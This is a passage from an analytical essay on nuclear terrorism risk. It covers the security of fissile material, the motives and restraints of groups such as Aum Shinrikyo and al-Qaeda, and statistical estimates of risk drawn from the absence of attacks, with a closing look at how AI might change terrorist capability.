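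The evidence about the sellers is somewhat reassuring. Most were opportunists with little planning or technical skill, and where investigators could establish a motive, it was mainly money. Some tried to sell harmless material as radioactive. Over the past decade, however, a few cases have looked better organised and funded. The trade may fail because guards protect the material well or because thieves cannot find serious buyers, but the database does not show which.

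### The break-in at Pelindaba

The most worrying known failure of physical security happened in South Africa, which secretly built nuclear weapons under apartheid and later dismantled them but kept the uranium. *The assault on Pelindaba*, an investigation by the American non-profit newsroom the Center for Public Integrity, reports that the Pelindaba research centre near Pretoria stores nearly a quarter of a ton of uranium that someone could readily make into a bomb.

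In November 2007 two teams of raiders attacked the site. Four armed men cut through the fence, disabled some of the alarms and stormed the emergency control centre, where they shot a man. They fled after a firefighter raised the alarm. The Center for Public Integrity found that they took only a mobile phone, which they soon threw away.

South Africa has always called the Pelindaba raid an ordinary burglary. Many American officials disagreed, and an unpublished inquiry ordered by the head of the state corporation that runs the site reportedly reached a different conclusion too. According to leaked South African intelligence papers, reported in Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables*, China sent the raiders, who escaped with a laptop. None of these accounts shows that the men wanted the uranium or could have reached it. If China did send them, the raid is also weak evidence of what a terrorist group could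 manage. But the outer defences failed at a site with enough material for several bombs, and the alarm depended partly on a firefighter being in the right place.

Insiders could make an attack like this unnecessary. The National Academies report that people linked to the Islamic State secretly watched a senior official in Belgium's nuclear industry, who worked at sites with enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs.

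### Iran's missing inventory

Iran now presents a different problem, because outsiders cannot check whether its material is where it should be. Before the strikes of June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. That is about ten times the IAEA's yardstick for a single weapon, although Iran would probably have to enrich it further before using it.

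By November 2026 the inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. A second war with the United States and Israel had begun in February, and Iran argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while it was under threat of attack. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

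This does not mean that a terrorist group has the uranium. The Iranian government may know where all of it is, and Lieber and Press give good reasons why it would not give any away. But if some went missing during a war or a change of regime, the outside world might not notice, because inspectors have lost track of the inventory and could not tell what was missing.

### The rules that governments have made

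The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, at first mainly covered material in international transport. An amendment that took effect in 2016 also requires its members to protect civilian material and facilities at home. The amended convention does not cover military stocks, which contain most of the world's highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA can review a country's security only when that country invites it.

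UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, forbids every UN member to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires members to pass laws against such attempts and to guard and account for the relevant materials. The Council adopted it soon after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan's known customers were all governments, which fits the view that enrichment technology is of little use to anyone without a state's support.

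The Nuclear Terrorism Convention of 2005 makes it a crime to possess radioactive material with intent to kill or cause serious damage, and obliges members to prosecute or extradite suspects. All three agreements set standards for custody but leave enforcement largely to national governments, which have to train and pay the guards, accountants and police who protect the material.

### How much of the record this explains

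Scarcity and custody could be enough to explain why no non-state actor has caused a nuclear explosion. If nobody outside government has had a weapon or enough material to make one, no attacks would be expected, however many people wanted to carry one out. The failures of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda to get a weapon fit this explanation.

However, the cost of producing fissile material is a more reliable barrier than the guarding of existing stocks. That cost would stop any number of motivated groups, because none of them could build and hide the plant. Guards have to stop only the thieves who actually come, and few serious ones seem to have come. Even so, criminals had kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1994, and armed men got into Pelindaba in 2007. If fifty well-funded groups had spent the 1990s looking for material, one of them might have found enough for a weapon. Weak demand may therefore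 explain some of the success credited to custody.

Less dangerous radioactive material is a rough comparison for the material used in nuclear weapons. Thieves have stolen or tried to steal radioactive material 730 times since 1993, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and nobody has recovered the material from more than half of the thefts during transport. Some industrial and medical sources are strong enough for a dirty bomb, yet nobody is known to have set one off. Many of the stolen sources are probably too weak, and many thieves wanted the truck or the scrap metal, but scarcity alone explains the absence of dirty bomb attacks much less well than it explains the absence of nuclear explosions.

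## What terrorist groups have wanted, and the few that sought a bomb

Scarcity alone does not explain why there have been no dirty bomb attacks, so part of the explanation probably lies with the people who might have carried them out. Most terrorist groups have also killed fewer people than their guns and explosives would have allowed. According to the social explanation, few groups have sought a nuclear bomb because killing on that scale would not have served their purposes.

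The best-known version comes from Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the American research institute RAND. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), he said in a 1975 talk at Los Alamos that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." The groups of that time, such as the Irish Republican Army, the Basque separatists of ETA and Italy's Red Brigades, had not killed in large numbers, and some bombers phoned warnings to their potential victims.

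In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), Jenkins argued that anything "nuclear" would attract terrorists mainly because the word itself creates fear and publicity. A hoax or a minor incident could produce both. He therefore ranked a nuclear explosion among the least likely threats in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976). But in *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977), he wrote that the question of whether any existing group would go nuclear could not be answered, and warned that new kinds of adversary might be more likely to do so.

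### Jenkins changes his mind

Such adversaries did appear. Miller recounts in *Catastrophe Update* that Bruce Hoffman, who had worked under Jenkins at RAND, challenged the claim almost twenty years later because of the rise of religious terrorism. Jenkins revised it in *The New Age of Terrorism*, published after the attacks of 11 September 2001, writing that many terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead." The worst attacks had killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001.

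He gives several reasons for the change. Long and brutal conflicts hardened the groups, and their more squeamish members dropped out. Ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism replaced political programmes. Terrorism also became so common that attacks had to kill more people to make the news. This last reason follows from his original claim, because the desire for publicity limited the death toll only while small attacks were still shocking.

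In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), Jenkins calls the threat overblown, while John Lauder, a former CIA official, thinks it is growing. Jenkins would treat nuclear terrorism as a lesser part of the danger from states, since the measures that keep states from getting bombs and protect existing material would also stop most terrorists. By then, his confidence rested at least partly on terrorists' lack of means as well as their lack of interest.

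### Why a group might hold back

A group that depends on supporters has to consider what they will tolerate. Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who studied terrorists, argues in *Prospects For Nuclear Terrorism* (1987) that mass killing would usually harm the cause of a group operating in its own country. A group attacking abroad is much less constrained, because the victims are not the people whose approval it needs. Post also worried that failing groups might try a spectacular attack because they had nothing left to lose.

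Jenkins noted that even jihadists argued about how many Muslim bystanders they may kill and whether beheadings do more harm than good. But these were practical arguments about particular victims and methods, and he still thought jihadists were ready to murder millions if necessary.

Fear of retaliation should also matter more to an organisation than to a suicide bomber, because a group that wants to survive, govern or negotiate has something to lose. *Terror In Extremis*, a review in The National Interest of a later book by Jenkins, summarises his view that martyrdom may appeal to individuals, while the group wants its operations to succeed. However, in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, Morgan considers deeply motivated terrorists very hard to deter and is more hopeful about deterring the people who help them. Deterring helpers would still be useful against a nuclear plot,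 which needs a lot of help.

Moral limits are harder to assess because a group can wear them down. Jenkins thought that terrorists had a sense of morality and that they worried too much bloodshed would split their group. Post shows that the wish to keep a group together can instead weaken restraint. When a member of the Heidelberg cell of West Germany's Red Army Faction asked whether it was right to shed innocent blood, the others fell silent and treated the question as disloyalty. Former members said they feared for their lives if they refused to take part. Post also cites an experiment in which groups from the US Army chose riskier policies than their members preferred privately. The wish to stay together restrains a group only if enough members object to mass killing and can safely say so.

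Of these restraints, terrorists' preference for weapons that work has the least to do with morality and is perhaps the most reliable. Jenkins reports that when analysts plan an attack from the terrorists' point of view, some exotic operations start to look unattractive or too difficult. Real terrorists may also consider many methods but keep returning to familiar ones, such as vehicle attacks. This preference restrains even people with no scruples, but only while familiar weapons are the better choice.

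### Whether a nuclear taboo binds them

In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would come to accept the use of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that widespread revulsion instead produced a taboo against using nuclear weapons of any size.

Her work concerns states, whose leaders had nuclear weapons and chose not to use them. No non-state actor is known to have faced that choice, so there is no direct evidence of what one would do, and the indirect evidence is thin. *Al Qaeda's Religious Justification of Nuclear Terrorism*, by the former CIA officer Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, examines how al-Qaeda's leaders publicly justified using weapons of mass destruction. Their effort suggests that they expected other Muslims to object, and that they saw the objection as something to argue away rather than a reason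 to stop.

*Breaking taboos* (2023), an article on why insurgents pursue chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, remarks that official alarm may seem puzzling given how rare such cases have been. A taboo could explain that rarity, but so could the difficulty of getting the weapons. A taboo could also attract a group that wants to shock. Jenkins expected the word "nuclear" to bring terrorists so much publicity in large part because of the same revulsion that makes a government hesitate.

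Any taboo may also depend on how states behave. The National Academies write that Russia ended a well-established norm of leaving nuclear power plants alone when it attacked and occupied plants in Ukraine. Terrorists seem unlikely to respect a norm that a nuclear-armed state has broken.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a group that none of these restraints held back. Much of what outsiders know about its weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on an early stage of the project, summarises the findings.

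Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in Germany, Russia and the United States. Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary elections of 1990, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. After that the cult had no wider public to please, and Asahara had little reason to fear retaliation because he wanted the world to end.

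The cult's violence had started before the elections. Members killed a follower who tried to leave, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks these crimes made the next ones easier and tied the killers to the group, since anyone who left would have been a murderer on the run. He finds little sign that moral inhibitions slowed the move from killing individuals to attacking crowds, though he is unsure how far this applies to other groups.

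Aum's nuclear effort never got far. The cult bought land in Australia where it meant to look for uranium, but even with a productive mine it would still have lacked an enrichment plant. It had money and contacts in Russia that might have given it access to the black market, but it never obtained any fissile material. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame the failure of the cult's complex engineering on fantasy, ideological constraints and erratic leadership. Members went to an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines, and were fascinated by the idea of putting mirrors several miles wide in space.

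Even so, Aum had scientists. Eurasia Review's *Aum Shinrikyo In Pursuit Of Nuclear Weapons* counts about 300, with degrees in medicine and the life sciences, and suggests that their training may have drawn the cult towards chemical and biological weapons. The figure is uncertain, because Bleek describes only a few people with relevant expertise. The head of the biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a doctor.

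Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released what it believed were biological weapons, in Tokyo and near other targets. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even members who exposed themselves by accident. Any one of several failures would probably have ruined the attacks, and Bleek emphasises that the cult lacked tacit knowledge. Asahara instead decided that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

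Aum then relied on chemical weapons because it preferred a weapon that worked, but its aim did not change. In 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in a residential district of Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring about 500, according to the US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020*. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin on several Tokyo subway trains. Thirteen people died and up to 6,000 sought medical treatment.

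The police finally stopped Aum. They raided its buildings two days after the subway attack and made hundreds of arrests, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the members then left, which suggests that most had not joined to end the world. The police had missed earlier chances. In 1990 they arrested three leaders for a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its biological releases. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

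### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's leaders said openly that they wanted weapons of mass destruction. Osama bin Laden told an interviewer in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty, and three years later his organisation killed nearly 3,000 people. It had no fixed base of supporters in the United States whose backing it could lose, so it fits the kind of group that Post expected to be less restrained.

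Al-Qaeda's actual efforts were more modest. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector, told a New York court in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million in the early 1990s. He did not know whether the sale went through, and there is no evidence that the uranium was fit for a weapon.

The more alarming contact was with Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists who met bin Laden in Afghanistan in August 2001. Mahmood had run a reactor that made plutonium for Pakistan's bombs, and believed that such weapons belonged to the whole Muslim world. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, later wrote that Mahmood told bin Laden the hardest part of building a bomb was getting fissile material, and that bin Laden asked what would happen if he already had some. No evidence found since suggests that he had any fissile material.

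Pakistan detained both scientists that October, and the American invasion of Afghanistan deprived al-Qaeda of its safe haven. The group had made contact with experts before it had anything for them to work on. Mahmood knew how to make nuclear material but not how to design weapons, so he could not have supplied everything the group lacked. But his case shows that a long and respected career in a state's nuclear programme does not always keep a specialist away from terrorists.

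Experts disagree about how serious the effort was. Mowatt-Larssen (2010), in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, portrays the leaders as patient and prepared to wait years for a weapon that could kill on a large scale. The Deccan Herald quotes his argument that they could easily have carried out small attacks with such weapons if they had wanted to. Their inaction may reflect patience, but a group under pursuit might also be unable to carry out a small attack. Jenkins adds a reason to be careful with intelligence about terrorists' plans. Analysts publish frightening scenarios, terrorists talk about them, and intelligence services may take that talk as confirmation. Bin Laden's statements and the meeting with the scientists are harder to dismiss in this way.

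### Chechen separatists and the Islamic State

Shamil Basayev, who led a television crew to his radioactive package in Moscow in 1995, wanted to show what Chechen separatists could do. Post had thought that the restraints against using a nuclear device for extortion were much weaker than those against setting one off. Basayev's package was not a nuclear device, but he used it for something similar to extortion. His restraint did not come from a general reluctance to kill civilians, since in 2004 he claimed responsibility for the seizure of a school in Beslan, where more than 330 people died, many of them children.

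Some Chechens may have wanted more than a threat. Russian officials reported in 2001 that terrorists had scouted nuclear warhead storage sites. After Chechen gunmen took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre in 2002, a Russian newspaper reported that they had first considered a nuclear research institute as a target. These accounts came from the Russian side of the war and do not show what the attackers would have done with a weapon. If the accounts are accurate, guards probably deterred the scouts, whereas Basayev made his own choice about the caesium.

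The Islamic State held far more radioactive material. When it captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, it took about 40 kilograms of uranium compounds from the university. The IAEA judged the compounds to be low-grade and no significant danger. The city also had two radiotherapy machines containing radioactive cobalt. When Iraqi forces retook Mosul in 2017, they found that the Islamic State had apparently never touched the cobalt.

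It is unclear why the Islamic State did not use the cobalt it held. Its fighters may not have known what they had, or may have been afraid to handle it. They may also have seen little use for it when they were already killing people every day with guns and car bombs. A moral objection is the least likely explanation, because the group used chemical weapons in both Iraq and Syria. A group can leave dangerous material unused for reasons other than restraint. The Islamic State's magazine published a scenario in which the group bought a nuclear bomb through corrupt officials in Pakistan, and people linked to the group watched a Belgian nuclear official, but there is no public evidence that it came close to obtaining fissile material.

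### The size of a plot

A nuclear plot needs many people, and any of them could talk, make a mistake or lose their nerve. Estimates of how many depend on what the plotters already have. Three physicists at Livermore produced a bomb design on paper, but running a plutonium plant would take several hundred staff. Benjamin Schwartz, a former US defence official, thought it conceivable that fewer than a hundred people could build a bomb and put it in place if they already had the fissile material.

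The more people know about a plot, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose that each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away before the attack, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of people, which is about 78 per cent for 12 people and 13 per cent for 100. If each person's chance of giving it away is 5 per cent, a plot of 100 has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI, or anything else, allowed fewer people to carry out a plot, it would weaken this restraint.

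These percentages are invented, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic because one member's arrest can expose everyone else and one frightening leader can keep them all quiet. The calculation should also count only the people who understand the plot, not everyone who works on it. In Aum, roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the crimes. Others staffed the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what they were for. The cult killed a would-be defector and ran its programmes for about five years. A leak also helps only if someone acts on it, as with the untested samples from 1993. Jenkins makes a similar point about the attacks of 11 September 2001, before which intelligence services had only fragments of the plot.

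Secrecy can also hinder a group. A group that tells its members little cannot easily pool their knowledge, and one that punishes doubt may never learn that its weapon does not work. Aum decided against asking legitimate suppliers for biological material because it feared that investigators could trace the request. Jenkins argues that major operations need cooperation and trust, which are hard to establish over the internet, so a group has fewer possible helpers than sympathisers.

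Post also points out that someone disturbed enough to want mass destruction for its own sake is usually too disturbed to work well in a small team. This probably rules out many lone fantasists, but it is less reassuring about groups. Most terrorists psychologists have studied are not seriously mentally ill, and ideology and group pressure together can lead fairly ordinary people to commit mass murder.

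### Who held back and who lacked the means

Social restraint fits the nationalist and left-wing groups of the 1970s and 1980s best. They had explosives, plenty of crowded targets and a public to win over, and they usually killed far fewer people than they could have. This is good evidence that they did not want mass death, but not that they would have turned down a nuclear bomb, since threatening to use one could have brought them attention without killing anyone.

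Aum and al-Qaeda wanted mass death but could not get a bomb. Neither had fissile material, and police or soldiers broke up their organisations before they found any. The Islamic State probably belongs with them, though its interest in a nuclear weapon is less well documented. The Chechens are a mixed case, since Basayev chose not to use what he had and others may have been looking for something worse. The Nautilus Institute's *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2018) concludes from the record that a determined group could acquire a nuclear capability, though with difficulty, so these failures do not guarantee that the next group will fail.

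Few terrorist groups wanted a bomb, which made nuclear material easier to guard. Social restraint therefore helped, even though it failed to stop the most dangerous groups from seeking a bomb.

Other groups did not rush to imitate Aum either. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after the cult's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. Groups may have concluded from Aum's example that simpler weapons work better. Aum had spent years and millions of dollars on exotic weapons and killed 13 people on the subway, while al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 with knives and hijacked airliners.

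## What the absence of a nuclear attack can show

No non-state actor has caused a nuclear explosion in 81 years. That record limits how high the yearly risk can plausibly have been, regardless of how much scarce material and weak demand each contributed to it.

### The rule of three

It is easy to read too much into a long period without a nuclear attack. In *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?* (2018), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison illustrates an argument by the investor Warren Buffett with two calculations. If the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack is 10 per cent a year, an attack within 50 years is almost certain. If it is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without an attack is 60.5 per cent, so half a century without one is compatible with a yearly risk of that size.

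The statistical rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of an event that has not yet happened. If attacks happen independently at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which is below 5 per cent when r is more than about 3/T. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/T. For 81 years without an attack, the bound is 3.7 per cent a year. The true rate may be far lower, but 3.7 per cent a year would mean a 31 per cent chance of at least one attack per decade.

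How much the absence of a nuclear attack shows about the risk depends on the year from which we start counting. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) thinks there is a reasonably strong case that before the late 1980s no group both wanted a nuclear weapon and had any chance of getting one. If so, the absence of an attack in those years is little evidence about the risk once such a group exists.

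| Starting point | Years without an attack | Upper bound per year | The same bound per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, the first nuclear weapons | 81 | 3.7% | 31% |
| 1988, roughly when Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda took shape | 38 | 7.9% | 55% |
| 2006, when Bunn published his model | 20 | 15% | 78% |

The rule also assumes a constant rate. If the rate varies, the limit applies to the sum of the yearly rates, which cannot plausibly be much more than 3. Seventy-one years of zero risk followed by ten years at 0.3 attacks a year would have had the same 5 per cent chance of producing no attacks as 81 years at 0.037 attacks a year. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular year.

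There are good reasons to think that some events have lowered the rate and others have raised it. Allison reports that 52 countries had weapons-usable nuclear material when the Soviet Union collapsed and only 24 still had it by 2016. American forces and their partners also killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. But in the same period North Korea built an arsenal, Pakistan developed small battlefield weapons that would be easier to steal, and the United States and Russia stopped most of their joint work on nuclear security after 2014.

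Survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be observed, matters little for the record of nuclear attacks by non-state actors. A bomb in one city would leave almost everyone else alive to record it, and nobody could hide the explosion. The bias matters more for human extinction, because anyone looking back would find that humanity had survived so far, however high the risk had been.

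### Allison's bets and Lugar's experts

The absence of a nuclear attack can be used to test forecasts that one would happen by a given date. In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison wrote that terrorists were "more likely than not" to explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within a decade, unless governments did significantly more to prevent it. He bet sceptical colleagues $51 against their $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014, and lost. In 2018 he stood by the estimate and put the chance of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51 per cent or higher, but none occurred in that period either.

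Allison compares his forecast to a coin with a 51 per cent chance of landing heads. One tail proves very little, and two in a row happen about a quarter of the time. He is right that his lost bets do not refute him, but he exaggerates in saying that it would take a lifetime without an attack to do so. By the usual 5 per cent standard, it would take a little over four decades. Even so, two decades without an attack favour a sceptic's forecast over his. A sceptic who had put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent a decade would have given that outcome a 98 per cent chance, about four times Allison's 24 per cent.

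Allison's 2004 forecast is harder to judge because it applied only if governments did no more to prevent an attack, and they did do more. He could claim that their efforts prevented the attack he had expected. But in 2018 he judged that new dangers had offset these successes, and his second forecast took both into account.

Richard Lugar, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, surveyed a larger group. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports answers from 85 of the 132 experts he approached. On average they gave a 29.2 per cent chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years. The median was lower, at 20 per cent, because a few very high answers pulled up the average. Estimates varied widely even for a five-year period, with nine experts putting the chance at 50 per cent or more and six putting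 it at or near zero.

The survey is an imperfect test of predictions about terrorism because the question included attacks by governments. In answer to a separate question, 79 per cent of respondents said terrorists were the more likely attackers, but the survey did not ask for the probability of a terrorist attack alone. Lugar wrote that it was not a scientific poll. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, add that the results apply only to the prominent experts Lugar chose. They also criticise his charts for putting all answers above zero and below 10 per cent in a single bar. That hides the difference between an answer of 9 per cent and one of 0.1 per cent, which is much of the disagreement between pessimists and sceptics.

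Even the experts' average forecast gave a 71 per cent chance of a decade without a nuclear attack, so their predictions about new nuclear states are easier to check. On average they expected 4 new nuclear states within ten years and 7.5 within twenty. At most one has emerged since, North Korea, which held its first test in 2006. By December 2009 one respondent was already calling the group's findings pessimistic in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). When the survey came out, Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal, whom Baxter and colleagues quote, argued that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk because it makes their expertise more valuable. The shortfall in new nuclear states is consistent with his argument but does not show why the experts were wrong.

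### A model that gives 29 per cent in ten years

Bunn, who also worked at Harvard, divided the problem into parts instead of estimating the answer directly. In his numerical example, two groups in the world want a nuclear weapon and have some chance of success. Each has a 30 per cent chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or the material for one, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. A group can choose among four routes:

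| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with inside help | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a government | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

An attempt therefore has a 20 per cent chance of obtaining a weapon or enough material to make one. Bunn gives the group a 40 per cent chance of turning what it has acquired into a working bomb, and then a 70 per cent chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.056, so about one attempt in 18 ends in a nuclear explosion. With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly probability of an explosion is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4 per cent. The probability over ten years is 29 per cent. Bunn notes that the match with Lugar's average is a coincidence.

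He presents these inputs as one plausible set and acknowledges that some have little support. He knew of between three and six attempts in the previous fifteen years. If those were all the attempts, and two groups were active for most of the period, each group's yearly chance of trying would be 10 to 20 per cent. He chose 30 per cent to allow for undetected attempts. With 10 to 20 per cent instead and the other inputs unchanged, his model gives an 11 to 21 per cent chance of a nuclear attack over ten years.

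The chances of success are harder to check. No known case of stolen bomb material seems to have involved a real buyer, and Bunn admits that a 20 per cent success rate on the black market may look too high. He also found no historical evidence that any group had asked a government for a bomb. Halving both the chance of success on every route and the chance of building a working bomb lowers the ten-year figure to 8 per cent.

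The known attempts all failed, but there were too few to show how likely an attempt is to succeed. Even six failures out of six are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a success rate as high as 39 per cent per attempt. If the success rate were Bunn's 5.6 per cent, six attempts in a row would all fail about 71 per cent of the time.

### Twenty barriers in a row

The political scientist John Mueller reached a very different answer by multiplying probabilities in much the same way. In *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008), he considers the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack vanishingly small because a group would have to overcome a series of 20 independent barriers. A group with an even chance at each barrier would clear them all about once in a million attempts, and a group with a one-in-three chance at each would do so about once in 3.5 billion.

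Kwok, in a student paper at the University of Ottawa, traces the idea to the analyst Michael Levi, who argued that a mistake at any stage means failure. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter in a guide for policymakers from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, makes the same argument without the arithmetic.

The argument is persuasive about how many things can go wrong, but the figure of one in a million depends on the barriers being independent, which they probably aren't. Money, discipline, a safe haven and competent leaders help with nearly every step, so a group that clears the first ten barriers is likely to be unusually good at clearing the next ten.

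A small amount of variation between groups makes a large difference to the chance of success. Suppose that 1 group in 100 is exceptional and has a 90 per cent chance at each of the 20 barriers, while the rest have slightly under 50 per cent, so that the average is still 50 per cent. An exceptional group gets through all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. A group picked at random then succeeds about once in 800 attempts, and almost all of that risk comes from the exceptional groups. If every group had a 50 per cent chance at each barrier, a group would succeed about once in a million attempts.

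The result also depends on the number of steps, which is partly a choice about how to describe the work. If Mueller had divided the same plot into ten steps and kept the even odds at each, he would have got a chance of success of about one in a thousand. Bunn uses only three stages after a group decides to try. His 5.6 per cent chance of success is equivalent to about 87 per cent at each of 20 steps, so the two men disagree about whether a serious group would usually complete a typical step or would fail about half the time.

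If each whole plot has a one-in-a-million chance, repetition hardly helps, since even a thousand plots would together have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an explosion. But a group may also be able to repeat a single step, for example by looking for another seller after a failed purchase. One retry at every barrier raises the chance of passing each from one in two to three in four, and the chance of clearing all 20 to about 1 in 300. With two retries at every barrier, the chance of clearing all 20 reaches 7 per cent, slightly above Bunn's figure. This overstates the terrorists' chances, because some failures end the plot, such as an arrest or a swindler disappearing with the group's money. Mueller's figure is still too low if even a handful of the barriers allow a second try.

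*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites Bunn and Mueller as an example of experts reaching vastly different conclusions with similar models. Neither had enough cases to estimate the chance of success at each stage, so their results mostly reflect the judgements they put in.

### What twenty quiet years change

The years since 2006 offer a modest test of Bunn's estimate. At 3.4 per cent a year, the chance of 20 years without an attack is 0.966^20, or about 50 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 98 per cent. The absence of an attack was therefore about twice as likely at the low rate as at the high one.

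Someone who considered the two rates equally likely in 2006 should now give the low rate about a 66 per cent chance. Someone who was 90 per cent confident in Bunn's rate then should still be 82 per cent confident in it. It would take about 89 years without an attack, from 2006 to roughly 2095, for the evidence to favour the low rate by 20 to 1.

Counting from 1945 instead would favour the low rate by about 15 to 1, but Bunn did not think his rate applied to the Cold War. When he chose his inputs, he also knew that no non-state actor had carried out a nuclear attack before 2006, so it would be unfair to test his model on those years.

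Even the two-to-one ratio may overstate the evidence against his estimate. He estimated the risk under the policies of 2006 and argued that better security could reduce it. In one of his examples, stronger protection of nuclear material cuts the ten-year risk from 29 to 14 per cent. Governments removed material from many countries in the following years, which made a period without an attack more likely even if his original estimate was right.

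The absence of an attack also hardly helps to decide between sceptics' estimates of the risk, even when those estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. The chance of twenty years without an attack is 98 per cent if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, and almost 100 per cent if it is one in a million.

### Several factors, one zero

The number of attacks depends on how many groups have the motive, how many of those have the capability, how often they try and how often they succeed. An absence of attacks puts an upper bound on the product of these factors, but not on any one of them. The upper bound of 3.7 per cent a year is equally consistent with one determined group that has a 3.7 per cent chance of success each year and with 3,700 groups that each have a chance of 1 in 100,000.

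Experts agree that no non-state actor has carried out a nuclear attack, but they disagree about why. The Cato Institute thinks terrorist groups have shown only limited desire for a bomb, perhaps because they looked into it and found it too hard. The National Academies believe the number of groups with a motive is probably growing, and that security programmes are part of the reason the risk is low. Allison also thinks that motives have multiplied since 2001, and that terrorists' main weakness is organisational. He warns that the situation could change suddenly if they gained more technical skill.

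These disagreements matter little for predicting next year's nuclear risk if nothing else changes, but they matter a great deal for predicting the effect of a technology that changes only one factor. If Allison is right, a tool that supplied planning and technical skill would remove the main restraint, whereas it would have much less effect if groups mostly lack the desire to carry out a nuclear attack.

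Suppose AI made a thousand times as many people capable of an equally deadly attack, while the share who tried and their rate of success stayed the same. An upper bound of 0.037 attacks a year would rise to 37 a year, which is too high to be reassuring. To be confident of less than one attack a century after this change, we would need to know that the earlier rate was below one attack per 100,000 years. By the rule of three, establishing this from the absence of attacks alone would take 300,000 years.

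Reassurance would therefore require separate evidence that motive is rare enough. The nuclear record is a poor source of that evidence, because the better the scarcity of fissile material explains the absence of attacks, the less we can infer about motive from that absence.

Attempts are better evidence of motive than explosions, because a group can try and fail. Bunn found no confirmed case in which terrorists had attacked a nuclear site from outside with the clear aim of stealing weapons or material. He called this "something of a puzzle", because some research reactors fuelled with highly enriched uranium had no more protection than a night watchman and a chain-link fence, and terrorists had shown elsewhere that they could overcome such defences. This is some evidence that few groups wanted the material badly enough to fight for it. But Bunn suggests that terrorists may not have known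 which sites held the uranium, or may have expected an open raid to start a manhunt that would catch them before they could build a bomb.

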